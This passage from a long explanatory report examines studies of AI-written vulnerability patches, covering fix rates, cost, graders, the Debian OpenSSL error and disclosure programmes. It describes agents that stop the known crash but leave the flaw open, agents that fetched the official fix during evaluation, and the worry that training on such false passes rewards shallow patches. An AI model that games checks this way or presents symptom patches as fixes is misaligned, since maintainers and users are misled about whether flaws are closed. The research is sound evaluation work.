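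1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, the group's own page, says 17% of all patches were robust. This fits the other figures, since removing 37.5% of the 26 clean fixes in every 100 patches leaves about 16. Hoodlet told Underhill that only about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause, but that can't be right if 37.5% of all fixes were fragile, because there would then be more fragile fixes among the clean ones than in the whole study.

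### Right, wrong and missing guidance

The prompts differed most in the guidance they gave the model about the cause of the flaw and how to repair it. In August, Underhill reported "fix-success" rates of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. In October, 1Password reported 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance.

October's 31% counts only clean fixes, while the August figures probably count every patch that closed the flaw, whatever else it changed. If the August figures counted only clean fixes, an overall rate as low as 26% would mean that more than two thirds of the patches came from prompts with wrong guidance. If they instead count every patch that closed the flaw, correct guidance led the models to close it in about 65 cases out of 100, but in 34 of those they also changed something they should have left alone. The October figure is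 more useful for judging whether agents should have to attempt a patch, because a maintainer can't accept a patch that breaks the program for its users.

The 15% is harder to interpret. 1Password presents it as the rate of clean fixes, but it is almost identical to the August figure for fixes of any kind. Both could be right only if nearly every fix made with wrong guidance was clean, but across the whole study, more than 40% of fixes were not. The true rate of clean fixes with wrong guidance may well be below 15%.

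Wrong guidance did much more harm than no guidance. According to Underhill, models often kept following a mistaken instruction even when running the program produced evidence against it. More detailed prompts raised the August success rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to stop the models from adding new vulnerabilities.

When an assistant writes its fix in the same session where it found the bug, as the Linux kernel's developers want, its own unchecked diagnosis guides the fix. Off-by-1 Labs tested mistaken instructions from a user, which a model might follow more or less closely than its own mistaken theory. Still, an operator who is unsure of the cause would probably get better patches by giving a fresh agent the reproducer without a diagnosis.

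### The cost for a hundred reports

An average attempt, including the automated validation, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. At those prices, one patch for each of 100 confirmed flaws, all as hard as these six, would cost $211 or $281. At the study's average rates, 26 of the patches would be clean, 20 would fix the flaw but change something else, and 54 would leave the flaw open, add a new one or both. Each clean fix would therefore cost $8 to $11. With correct guidance throughout, there would be 31 clean fixes at $7 to $9 each.

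But the operator doesn't know which 26 patches are the clean ones. 1Password calls finding out "itself a nontrivial task", and the researchers did not measure its cost. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed 45 minutes per patch, and at that pace reading 100 patches would take 75 hours. At about $72 an hour, the rate implied by Contrast Security's example of the $315 scan, this would cost $5,400, roughly 20 to 25 times the model fees. Patches for flaws that need changes in several files would probably take longer to check.

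Mierczuk and colleagues go further, arguing in a passage Wheeler quotes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that anyone who understands the code well enough to judge such a patch could often have written a correct one. If so, a patch for this kind of flaw saves the maintainer almost no work. The kernel's older reporting guide argues that even a discarded fix may help maintainers understand the bug. That seems more likely when the patch is nearly right than when it leaves the flaw open, as about half of these patches did.

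A duty to attempt a patch would make the operator pay the $211. The $5,400 for an expert to read the patches would fall on the maintainers unless the operator had to pay that too.

### Is an unreviewed patch worse than none?

In August the researchers concluded that the expected value of an AI-written patch that no human has reviewed is "net-negative by a considerable margin", as TechRadar quotes them. The outcome rates alone can't establish this average over good and bad patches, because it also depends on how much harm a failed patch does.

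Suppose a clean fix scores one point, a fix that changes other behaviour scores half a point, and each new vulnerability subtracts a point. A hundred unreviewed patches then score about 34 points, before any deduction for the 51 or so that leave the original flaw open. If those 51 do no harm, the patches are well worth having. If each of them subtracts two thirds of a point, the total falls to about zero, and if each subtracts a full point, it falls to about −17.

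A failed patch can do that much harm when a project releases it, announces a fix and stops working on the flaw. Users then believe they are safe while the flaw is still open. The researchers' conclusion is plausible for patches that go straight into released software, although "considerable" goes beyond what they measured. Half a point may be too generous for a patch that breaks the program for many users.

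But requiring agents to attempt a patch would not normally put patches straight into software. Maintainers would receive each patch as a draft, knowing the flaw was still open, and a failed patch would mainly waste the time they spent on it. In October, 1Password did not repeat the claim about expected value, and called a generated patch "a candidate, not proof that the vulnerability is fixed".

### What the critics found

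Wheeler points out that many news reports didn't mention that the group had chosen complex flaws on purpose. Most vulnerabilities need smaller repairs, so the 26% is weak evidence of how often an AI patch for an ordinary flaw will work. The October account has "complex, novel vulnerabilities" in its title, but its outcome rates are the same as in August.

In September, Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, published a review of the study. According to Wheeler, the reviewers found that some prompts had ordered the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test anything. The researchers had also used only the default reasoning settings, not the highest ones. 1Password now accepts that these settings and its cost limits may have held the models back, but says it wanted to imitate conditions developers plausibly work under. Some developers do give bad instructions, but the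 overall average depends heavily on how many bad prompts the researchers chose to include, so the result for correct guidance is more useful.

Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) stopped the exploit that came with the flaw, excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the maintainers' fix. This is consistent with the lower figures because a patch can stop one exploit and leave others working. A simple test would therefore achieve little. About 86% of these patches might have passed the kernel procedure's check with the reproducer, although the graders thought only 46% fixed the flaw without adding another.

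*P2Patch* (2026) offers separate evidence about that gap. Its automated system wrote a patch that blocked the first exploit, then searched for another way to trigger the same flaw. It found one in 41% of runs and confirmed it by running the program. If 41% of the 2,634 patches had failed the same way, about half of the total would have held, which is close to the graders' 46%. The two experiments used different software, so the match may be a coincidence.

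Anthropic told 1Password that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended verifying patches by running the software instead of just reading the code, with experts still giving the final approval. *P2Patch* supports this, if the test includes new attacks as well as the original one. An operator could run such attacks before sending a patch, which would spare maintainers many weak patches. But attacks can't reveal every change in ordinary behaviour, and the developer's test that might reveal those changes usually doesn't exist yet.

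Skilled help may improve the results too. In a SANS newsletter (2026), an expert commenting for the security training organisation reported "remarkably good" results when a person with the right skills challenged the AI's patches and made it try again. Off-by-1 Labs tested automated revision, but not this kind of expert help. It also didn't ask human programmers to fix the same six flaws, so we don't know how much worse the models did than people would have. The kernel developers' mistake in their Copy Fail fix suggests that people would not have scored 100%.

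The study can't settle the kernel developers' claim that an AI assistant that finds a bug is able to fix it, because the researchers told the models about the flaws and did not test whether the models could have found them. The results are still a strong reason to let operators report complex flaws without a working patch. The tested models are also older now, and CyberScoop noted in August that they did not include Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which the companies promoted as much stronger at security work.

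1Password had a commercial reason to seek attention for the study. It was launching a research group, and it displays the results on a page that also promotes its products. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) listed arithmetic errors and missing references, and objected that the "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. Hussain asked for a correction or a retraction.

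The critics have connections too. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a repair programme whose patches the study criticises. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits, and all three researchers who wrote the study worked there immediately before joining 1Password. Anthropic sells one of the models they tested. Off-by-1 Labs has at least published its grading software and all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, so other researchers can have people regrade them.

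## Patches that pass the tests but not the developers' own checks

Off-by-1 Labs used language models to grade its patches, and the models missed many errors. The developer's test, which maintainers write with their own fix, is more dependable, and researchers can later run it on an AI-written patch. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, did this for 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects. When the best model they tried produced a patch that seemed to work, the patch failed the developer's test a third of the time.

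### Four checks

For each bug, an agent received the faulty code and a description of the problem, and wrote a patch. The researchers then tested the patch with four checks that the developers' own fix had passed.

They first built the program with the patch applied. This rules out patches that break the build, but a patch that deleted Daybook's weekly summary would still build.

They then ran the proof of concept ten times, because some flaws don't appear on every run. A patch fails if the program still crashes, so a patch that blocks only the known trigger, like the obvious one for Daybook, would pass.

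The project's regression suite came next. The developers wrote its tests before they knew about the flaw, and often had no tests for closely related behaviour.

Finally, the researchers added the developers' test, which they took from the same change as the official fix. Daybook's test would catch a patch that hid private titles from everyone, including the owner, but it covers only what the developers thought to test.

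Anyone who runs an agent can do the first three checks before sending a report, but the developer's test normally doesn't exist yet.

### A valid request that PHP refused

PHP's range() function makes a list running from one value to another. It can list numbers or letters, and it deliberately accepts a mixture of a number and text. For example, range(9.9, '0') should treat the text '0' as a number and count down from 9.9 in steps of one, which gives ten numbers.

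PHP internally labels each type of value with a code, such as 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for an array. The range() function checked whether both values were text by adding their codes and testing whether the total was at least 12. Two text values total 12, but so do a decimal number and an array. Given that pair, PHP treated the number as text and crashed.

The developers replaced the addition with a separate check of each value, so that mixed pairs go to the code for numbers. An AI-written patch kept the addition and put a check just before the point of the crash, so that PHP stops with an error message if either value isn't text. Both patches prevent the crash and pass PHP's older tests.

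The developer's test calls range(9.9, '0') and compares the result with the ten expected numbers. The AI patch fails because it produces an error instead of a list. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, March 2026) prints the test in full. According to the test's title, this permitted call was also the one that crashed in the original bug report, though Le and colleagues give a different crashing call. The patch therefore didn't break anything that had worked. Replacing a dangerous crash with a harmless error is a reasonable stopgap, but PHP still couldn't do what its manual promises.

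### Results by model

Le and colleagues ran all 112 cases once with each of three Claude models:

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the regression suite | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

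The regression suites caught few of the bad patches. With Opus 4.7, 44 patches failed the developer's test but only six failed the regression suite, so at least 38 of the 44 passed it. With Sonnet 4.0, 25 patches did not even stop the proof of concept, and at least 22 of those passed the suite. A patch that changed nothing would usually pass too, so an operator who reports that "all existing tests pass" has shown that the patch does no obvious damage, but has shown very little about whether it works.

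Le and colleagues conclude that newer models are improving much faster at suppressing symptoms than at satisfying developers. Their figures only partly support this. Compared with Sonnet 4.0, Opus 4.7 produced 14 more patches that stopped the proof of concept and 19 more that passed the developer's test. Most of the gain on the developer's test came with Opus 4.7. The conclusion is better supported by the proportional drop in failures. Failures on the proof of concept fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while failures on the developer's test fell by less than a third, from 63 to 44. Each model was run only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

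### What the agent has to work with

The researchers also tested how much it helps to tell an agent how to build and test the project. For C and C++ projects, which each have their own build procedure, these instructions raised the number of Sonnet 4.0 patches that stopped the proof of concept from 18 of 25 to 23. The number that passed the developer's test rose only from seven to nine. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, where standard commands work for almost any project.

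A proof of concept helped when the agent could read it. In the Go cases, it was a short program that called the faulty function. When the agent was given this program, 59 of 62 patches stopped it from working, up from 43, and 30 passed the developer's test, up from 26. In the C and C++ cases, the proof of concept was usually a file of meaningless bytes, and the agent did no better with it. The descriptions of those bugs already included a crash report that pointed to the fault, so the file added little.

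The agents in the comparison of models worked without a proof of concept. An agent that has just found a flaw would normally have one, so Opus 4.7 might do somewhat better in practice than in the table. But the researchers wrote 37 of the 62 Go programs themselves, for bugs that developers had already fixed, and a hurried finder's program may be less clear. A readable reproducer still seems worth asking for, because it takes the finder little effort and is also useful to a maintainer who would rather have an AI tool write the fix.

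### Fixes the agents looked up

In separate trials with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, Le and colleagues left the answers accessible to the agent. One bug was in a Go package for the xz compression format. The agent's first four actions after reading the description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official patch. The agent then wrote a similar patch, which passed every check.

Another bug was in bluemonday, a package that strips dangerous code out of web pages. The description mentioned that an older bug had come back, so the agent searched the project's history, found the earlier fix and followed it almost line by line. The researchers don't call this cheating, since a human developer would have done the same. It would be good practice on a real report, but it misleads people who want to know how an agent would handle a new flaw with no published fix. For the main results, the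 researchers therefore cut off internet access and deleted each project's history.

A model may also reproduce a fix from its training data. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' patches for older flaws with the developers' fixes and found that about a quarter were extremely similar. That doesn't prove the models had memorized all of them, because most competent programmers would fix a missing length check by adding much the same check in the same place.

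These false successes can also affect later models, because AI companies train models on records of successful repairs. If a repair counts as successful whenever the proof of concept stops working and the old tests still pass, the PHP patch qualifies. Le and colleagues warn that training on such false passes teaches models to write more shallow patches like this one. Rejecting correct patches because of faulty tests discourages good work. They didn't train a model to measure either effect, so both are untested, though plausible. This matters for the proposal that AI companies should train their models to draft a fix for every flaw they find. A company would need an automatic way to decide which drafts to reward, and the easiest checks to run are the ones the PHP patch passed.

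### When a good patch fails the test

A patch can fail the developers' test and still be sound. In the web framework Fiber, an agent repaired the root cause and extended one of the project's tests to cover the repair. The developers had changed the same test in their own fix, so the evaluation script could not insert their version and recorded a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to 32% of cases in a single run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' test.

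Other patches fail because the tests are very exact. Yu and colleagues show that the developers' tests for libxml2, a library for reading XML files, compare the program's error message with a stored copy, so a patch that rejected the same bad file with a differently worded message would fail. A test for the Python language requires a particular type of error. This strictness has some justification, because other programs may depend on getting that type.

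OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of part of a well-known set of general programming tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate among developers' security tests could be much lower, both because of that selection and because the tasks were not security fixes. For a newer set, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they check too little. *PatchEval-Verified*, a collection of 230 vulnerabilities for testing repair agents, now has revised tests so that a valid repair doesn't have to copy the official patch.

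Le and colleagues accept that some developers' tests may be too narrow, but they don't break down why the 33 patches failed. In the March study, Yu and colleagues collected up to 30 patches for each of 209 flaws, from three repair systems running on older models. For 28% of the flaws, some patches passed the proof of concept and the existing tests, but all of those patches failed the developer's test. Perhaps the models got these flaws wrong every time, or perhaps the tests required something that no outsider could have guessed. Running the agent again would not have helped the operator in either case.

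Bad patches can pass the developer's test too. Yu and colleagues read the patches that had passed and judged that about 10% got around a check without repairing the fault. The one-third failure rate among seemingly good patches with Opus 4.7 is therefore only a rough estimate of how many were bad, and it could be too high or too low.

### What experts found in patches that passed

People can judge a patch without requiring it to match the official one. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) checked patches automatically, then had experts read only those that passed. In May they compared their own repair system, Kumushi, with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Both ran on GPT-5.2 and tried to repair 178 flaws in C and C++ programs.

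The automatic checks were tougher than those in most studies. A patch had to stop the proof of concept, pass the existing tests, and then withstand 12 hours of fuzzing aimed at finding other ways to cause the crash. Kumushi produced 152 patches that passed these checks, and Codex produced 153.

Three graduate students with security research experience then read each patch without knowing which system had written it. They consulted the developers' fix but did not assume it was correct, because developers also sometimes repair only the symptom. They judged that 85% of Kumushi's patches and 78% of Codex's repaired the root cause. That difference could be due to chance, but a direct comparison gave stronger evidence of a difference. On the 144 flaws for which both systems had a passing patch, the students preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and rated the rest equal.

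Kumushi's advantage seems to come from working harder to find the cause of each crash. Before the model writes a patch, the system generates many variants of the crash, records which parts of the program run each time, and gives the model the 20 most suspicious functions. This makes it more expensive, averaging $4.02 per flaw against $0.86 for Codex. Its patches also contained unrelated changes more often (28% against 22%), which a maintainer also has to read.

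In one case, a malformed audio file made the library libsndfile write past the end of a block of memory. Codex correctly noted that the library should check the file's layout before decoding it, but after reading more of the code, it dropped most of the idea and added a guard at the point of the crash. A maintainer might have learned more from Codex's note than from the patch.

Across both systems, 57 of the 305 patches (19%) that remained after 12 hours of fuzzing treated only the symptom. That is lower than the 33% in the Northwestern study. The fuzzing had already removed some weak patches, and the readers could accept a good repair that differed from the developers'. They mainly checked whether a patch fixed the root cause, while a developer's test can fail a patch over a detail of the output.

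*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The paper, published in August, evaluated six repair methods, all using older models, on 100 flaws in Python software. Of 119 patches that passed a security test, 104 also passed the project's other tests. Two of the researchers read those 104 and judged 98 of them (94%) equivalent to the developers' fix.

But the security test in that study came from the developers' own fix, and the agents were given the commands for running the checks and the line numbers the developers had changed. They could therefore work towards something close to a developer's test, whereas Le and colleagues had withheld such tests from their agents. It seems that once a good test of the intended behaviour exists, a patch that passes it is usually right. Even so, the best agent, OpenHands using Claude Sonnet 4, correctly repaired only 41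 of the 100 flaws. The same model repaired four when it had to answer in one go without running anything, so a rule that asks for a patch should expect the agent to have run the program.

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026), an analysis from March, examined 319 one-shot patches that a model from Google's Gemini Flash family wrote, without any tools, for 64 flaws in Java software. Only 79 (25%) were fully correct. Another 164 (51%) failed both the security test and at least one of the project's tests. The most misleading were the 33 (10%) that passed all of the project's tests but left the flaw open.

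The model's success depended heavily on the type of flaw. It correctly repaired 45% of the endless loops, where it is fairly clear that the program should stop, but none of its 40 attempts to fix missing or faulty input checks was correct. Al-Maamari attributes this to the need to know what counts as valid input in each application. An expert wrote the two safety checks that broke FFmpeg's game videos, and they went wrong for the same reason.

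### What newer models may change

All of these studies found patches that passed an automatic check but were still wrong, but averaging their rates would be meaningless because they measured such different things. The models they tested are also getting old. Shen and colleagues included a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol, when they tested 11 agents in September, along with the top three systems from DARPA's contest. They used 213 tasks in which the correct fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered fix would not fit.

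The three best agents stopped the original proof of concept in more than 97% of the tasks. When the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, the rate fell to between 75% and 82%. It fell to roughly half when the program also had to behave normally on harmless input. None of the 11 agents solved 67 of the tasks, and a larger budget hardly helped. The tasks were deliberately hard, so these rates can't show whether the newer models are better or worse than Opus 4.7 was in the Northwestern study. They do suggest that agents can stop the known crash almost routinely but are less reliable at preserving the program's normal behavior.

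Attacking a patch before sending it narrows the gap between passing the tests and passing the developers' own checks. *P2Patch* raised its score on hidden security tests from 0.78 to 0.85 by repairing each patch against the new attacks it had found.

Better models could also avoid some patches that block legitimate users by reading the documentation. PHP's manual explains that range() accepts mixtures, so an agent could have found out that the error message was wrong. An agent could also make its mistakes easier to spot. As Yu and colleagues describe, developers often produce their test by running the fixed program on the proof of concept and recording the result, and several projects have scripts for this. An agent could do the same with its own patch and attach the result to the report. In the PHP case, a maintainer who knew the correct result would have seen an error instead of ten numbers,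 without reading the patch.

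## Fixes that cause new faults: Debian's OpenSSL error and later counts

Human programmers also write patches that pass every available check and later turn out to be wrong. In the example Brian May cited on oss-security, Debian disabled two lines of code in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2006 to stop a testing tool's warnings, and for almost two years its users made encryption keys that an attacker could guess.

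### Two identical lines

Encryption keys have to come from random numbers that nobody else can predict, so OpenSSL collects unpredictable data in a pool. One routine adds data to the pool and another draws random numbers from it.

In April 2006 a Debian user reported warnings from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. According to Edge (2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*), Valgrind had caught OpenSSL reading memory before storing anything in it. That is usually a bug, but OpenSSL's developers had done it on purpose, hoping the memory's leftover contents would make the pool of data it used to generate random numbers a little harder to predict. Cox (2008, *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*) calls the practice mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking".

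Kurt Roeckx, the Debian developer who investigated, traced the warnings to two lines that looked the same, and he disabled both. Each line mixed the contents of a block of memory into the pool. In the routine that draws numbers, the line was optional, and OpenSSL already had a setting to switch it off for people using such tools, but in the routine that adds data, it was the step that put the new data into the pool.

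From then on, OpenSSL discarded the unpredictable data it collected but kept counting it, so it never warned that the pool was short of randomness. The only input left that was even slightly unpredictable was the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. So Debian's tool for making SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers, could produce only 32,767 different keys of each type and size. An attacker could make all of them in advance and try each one.

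Debian introduced the change in September 2006 and announced the flaw in May 2008. Ubuntu and other distributions based on Debian inherited the flaw. Installing the repaired version didn't make existing keys safe, so users had to replace them. A computer that had never run Debian was also at risk if it accepted a key made on a Debian machine.

### Why it looked harmless

One user who reported the warnings had suggested a fix that Cox considers correct. Roeckx instead changed a shared routine. He argued, sensibly, that the fault had to be there because other parts of OpenSSL set off the same warning. The shared routine was the right place for the repair in the Daybook example, but OpenSSL's was working properly.

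On 1 May 2006 he wrote to OpenSSL's development mailing list, quoted both lines, and said he had "no idea what effect" removing them would have on the random number generator. Ulf Möller, writing from an OpenSSL address, replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second person reported that the existing setting had stopped the warnings, but also seemed to support the removal.

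Roeckx's message gave line numbers without naming the routines, and Cox suspects that Möller answered without looking at the code. *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008), a post by a Debian developer, suggests that Möller also misunderstood the question, thinking Roeckx wanted a version for debugging rather than one that millions of computers would run.

Nobody at OpenSSL reviewed the patch itself, because Roeckx never submitted it. Edge thinks OpenSSL would have been very unlikely to accept it. Microsoft's *More proof that crypto should be left to the experts* quotes a comment in which the OpenSSL team said it would have "fallen about laughing" at the patch and then explained what a terrible idea it was. But the team was hard to reach. One member said Roeckx should have written to a different address, which Edge could not find in OpenSSL's documentation.

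More testing would probably not have helped, because the numbers from any single run still looked random. The problem appeared only when somebody compared many runs, and Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught it. According to readers' comments on Cox's article, Luciano Bello discovered the flaw by accident when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

One common reaction was that people shouldn't fix bugs they don't understand. *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* objects that this advice is hard to follow, because people sometimes think they understand code when they don't. An AI agent can make the same mistake, and its patch can look as successful as Roeckx's did, because the tool's warnings stop and the program still seems to work.

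May was right to use the case as a warning about simple patches that look good. The case is a weaker argument against sending patches to maintainers, because this patch caused harm without reaching upstream. A rule requiring Roeckx to send his patch to OpenSSL would have shown it to the people most likely to reject it.

### How often human fixes fail

The Debian error was unusually harmful, but faulty fixes are common. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson examined 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix.

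Li and Paxson found more than one change for 682 of the vulnerabilities. They treated the changes as a single fix in the 242 cases where developers had made them all within a day, then read a random 50 of the remaining 440. The first fix was incomplete in 26 of the 50 and caused a new error in 17, with four cases having both problems. From this they estimated that about 7% of all security fixes were incomplete, about 5% caused a new error, and about 11% had at least one of these problems.

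The true rate is probably higher, because the search missed any correction that didn't mention the original fix. Typically, an incomplete fix stayed incomplete for half a year, while developers repaired a harmful one in about a month.

Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), found higher rates for bugs in general. They studied Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one, and judged that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for released software were wrong and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks, the share was 39%.

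They also found that developers who had never worked on the file before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. Most finders who send a patch to an unfamiliar project haven't worked on the file either, whether or not they use AI. But the 27% doesn't show that newcomers make more mistakes, since they may also have written 27% of the correct fixes.

A newer count seems much more favourable. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) started with 25,113 vulnerabilities and read the records of all 1,646 that had more than one patch in the US National Vulnerability Database. The first fix was incomplete in 641 cases (2.6% of the 25,113), and a fix introduced a new bug in 119 (0.5%). One incomplete patch, for the Linux file system XFS, rejected numbers that were too large, but the program could treat a very large number as negative and accept it. The developers took another 18 days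 to correct this.

The low percentages don't show that developers have improved. Qi and colleagues counted only patches listed in the database, and Li and Paxson had found that the database often lacks later patches. When Li and Paxson searched the projects' own histories, the share of vulnerabilities with several patches rose from 11.5% to 22%.

In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) counted about eight follow-up fixes within two years for every hundred Linux kernel fixes. The rate was about ten times as high for fixes of 41 to 80 lines as for fixes of one or two lines.

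### Vulnerabilities added by developers and by AI

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used SWE-bench to compare people with AI directly. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each with the change that resolved it. Few of these issues concern security, so the study measured how often a person or an AI adds a vulnerability while working on something else, which is roughly what happened at Debian.

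Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote patches for all of the roughly 21,000 issues. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano wrote patches for only the 2,294 issues in the test set. Each model received the issue and the files the developers had changed. The researchers ran three automated code scanners on the files before and after each patch. If at least two scanners reported new problems in the same file, a researcher read the findings and discarded false alarms.

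They applied the same procedure to the developers' patches and to published patches from four agent frameworks, which let a model explore a project and edit it over many steps:

| Who wrote the patches | Issues | New vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | about 21,000 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | about 21,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
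| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Llama added 11 times as many vulnerabilities as the developers across the full collection (135 against 12), while GPT-5.4 nano added one and a half times as many on the test set. Much of that difference comes from the choice of issues. On the test set alone, Llama added nine vulnerabilities, GPT-5.4 nano three and the developers two, but numbers this small could easily differ by chance. Scaling up the developers' two would give about 19 for the full collection, but they actually added 12.

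Even Llama's patches added a vulnerability in only about 0.6% of issues, but some of the mistakes were serious. One issue was a request for stronger password protection. Instead of using the project's existing method, Llama wrote a new one that was easier to attack.

The comparison favours the developers in one respect, because their patches had already passed their projects' review and the AI patches had not. The scanners may also have missed more of the developers' mistakes. The researchers checked 60 warnings that only one scanner had raised and found six real problems, four of them in developers' patches. The developers' patches also resolved their issues, while the four frameworks resolved only 22% to 34% of theirs, so a maintainer would have rejected many of the AI patches, perhaps including some of the vulnerable ones.

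### Sprawling patches and incomplete reports

OpenHands introduced 44 vulnerabilities, most of the total from agent frameworks, and 35 of them came from three issues. For one of those issues, it produced a patch of more than 500,000 lines. Its vulnerable patches changed 344 files on average, compared with 11 for all its patches. The other three frameworks each added two to four vulnerabilities, close to the two that developers added.

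A bug in the web framework Django made it produce an invalid database query. Django's developers fixed it by removing the part that didn't belong. OpenHands's patch instead bypassed Django's usual way of building queries and assembled its own, which could let an attacker insert commands. A maintainer might reasonably refuse to read an AI patch that rewrites far more than the flaw requires.

Llama's vulnerable patches also changed more files than its average patch (1.7 versus 1.3), although they contained fewer lines. The project's size and complexity made no clear difference. Sajadi and colleagues advise splitting large repairs into smaller ones, but did not test whether this makes patches safer.

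The issues behind Llama's vulnerable patches included example code less often than issues overall (47% against 59%), though the association was weak. Only 40% of the bug reports among them described what the program should have done, and 65% explained how to reproduce the bug. The researchers didn't collect these last two figures for the other issues, so they can't show that incomplete reports lead to more vulnerabilities. Such a link would make sense, since a model has to infer the intended behaviour when the report doesn't describe it.

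### What to compare AI patches with

In the Off-by-1 Labs experiment, about 4.5% of AI patches added a new vulnerability. That figure is not directly comparable to the 5% of human security fixes that Li and Paxson found had caused a new error. They counted errors of every kind in fixes that projects had already adopted, while Off-by-1 Labs counted only new vulnerabilities in unreviewed drafts for unusually hard flaws. A fairer test would give maintainers drafts by programmers and by agents for the same flaws, without saying who wrote them, and count the mistakes that remained after review.

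It would be unreasonable to demand perfection from either, because by Li and Paxson's estimate about one in nine of a project's own security fixes later needs correcting, and the project cannot know in advance which ones.

An AI patch may also be the only one available for a while. Li and Paxson found that 21% of vulnerabilities had no fix when they became public, and about a quarter of those still had none 30 days later. Suppose an AI writes patches for 100 such flaws. Fifty patches work, 45 do nothing, and five leave the flaw open and add another, so users face 55 flaws instead of 100. This is a clear improvement if the flaws are equally serious and maintainers keep working on the 50 original flaws that are still open. If maintainers believe those are fixed, users could stay exposed for months, as they did after the incomplete human fixes.

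If there is no real flaw, it is safer to leave the code alone. Valgrind's warnings annoyed developers, but the code that caused them put no user at risk until Debian changed it. The same applies to the curl report that had the problem backwards. An agent that must attempt a patch should therefore have to confirm the flaw first, as the Linux kernel's procedure already requires.

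## Glasswing, Patch the Planet and Codename MDASH: what happens to reports sent in bulk

In 2026, three large programmes put people between the AI that finds flaws and the maintainers who deal with them. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with the security companies Trail of Bits, HackerOne and Calif. GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, ran a smaller pilot called Codename MDASH. All three send repairs or suggested repairs with at least some of their reports, and have published how many flaws maintainers later fixed.

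### What Anthropic promises to send

Under Glasswing, which began in spring 2026, Anthropic's models, including Mythos, search open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and the company reports them privately. In its policy for these reports, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises "suggested fixes where we can". If it has the source code and its tools produce a candidate patch, the company includes the patch, labels where it came from, and offers to work with the maintainer on a "production-quality fix".

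Anthropic's policy is to send a patch if it has one. The policy doesn't commit the company to attempting a patch for every flaw, testing it, or holding a report back until a patch exists. Maintainers get the warning even when there is no patch, which avoids the worst effect of a strict duty to patch, but they can't count on help with the repair.

The policy also says that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding. Six outside security firms do most of this work. They reproduce the flaw, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report. Anthropic (2026) describes this review as the step that limits the programme's pace. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route.

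The 94% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the project never promised to protect against them. At curl, 41 of the 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner were real problems, a similar share, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

Most reports went directly to maintainers instead of through the firms. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings this way and warns that they may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but the company doesn't publish how many of the 3,225 went to them.

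Findings held in a queue can be out of date by the time they are reported. The security company VulnCheck examined the findings whose details Anthropic had revealed and found 18 that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. It expects more such cases as unreported findings age. A rule that delayed each report further to wait for a patch would add to the problem.

While a finding waits for a human reviewer, an agent can draft and test a patch without delaying anything. People would need extra time to check those patches. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed 45 minutes per patch. At that rate, reading one for each of the 6,009 confirmed findings would take about 4,500 hours and, at $72 an hour, cost about $325,000. Anthropic could afford that far more easily than the maintainers could, but the same reviewers would then have less time for findings that nobody has checked.

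### 5,087 reports, 629 known fixes

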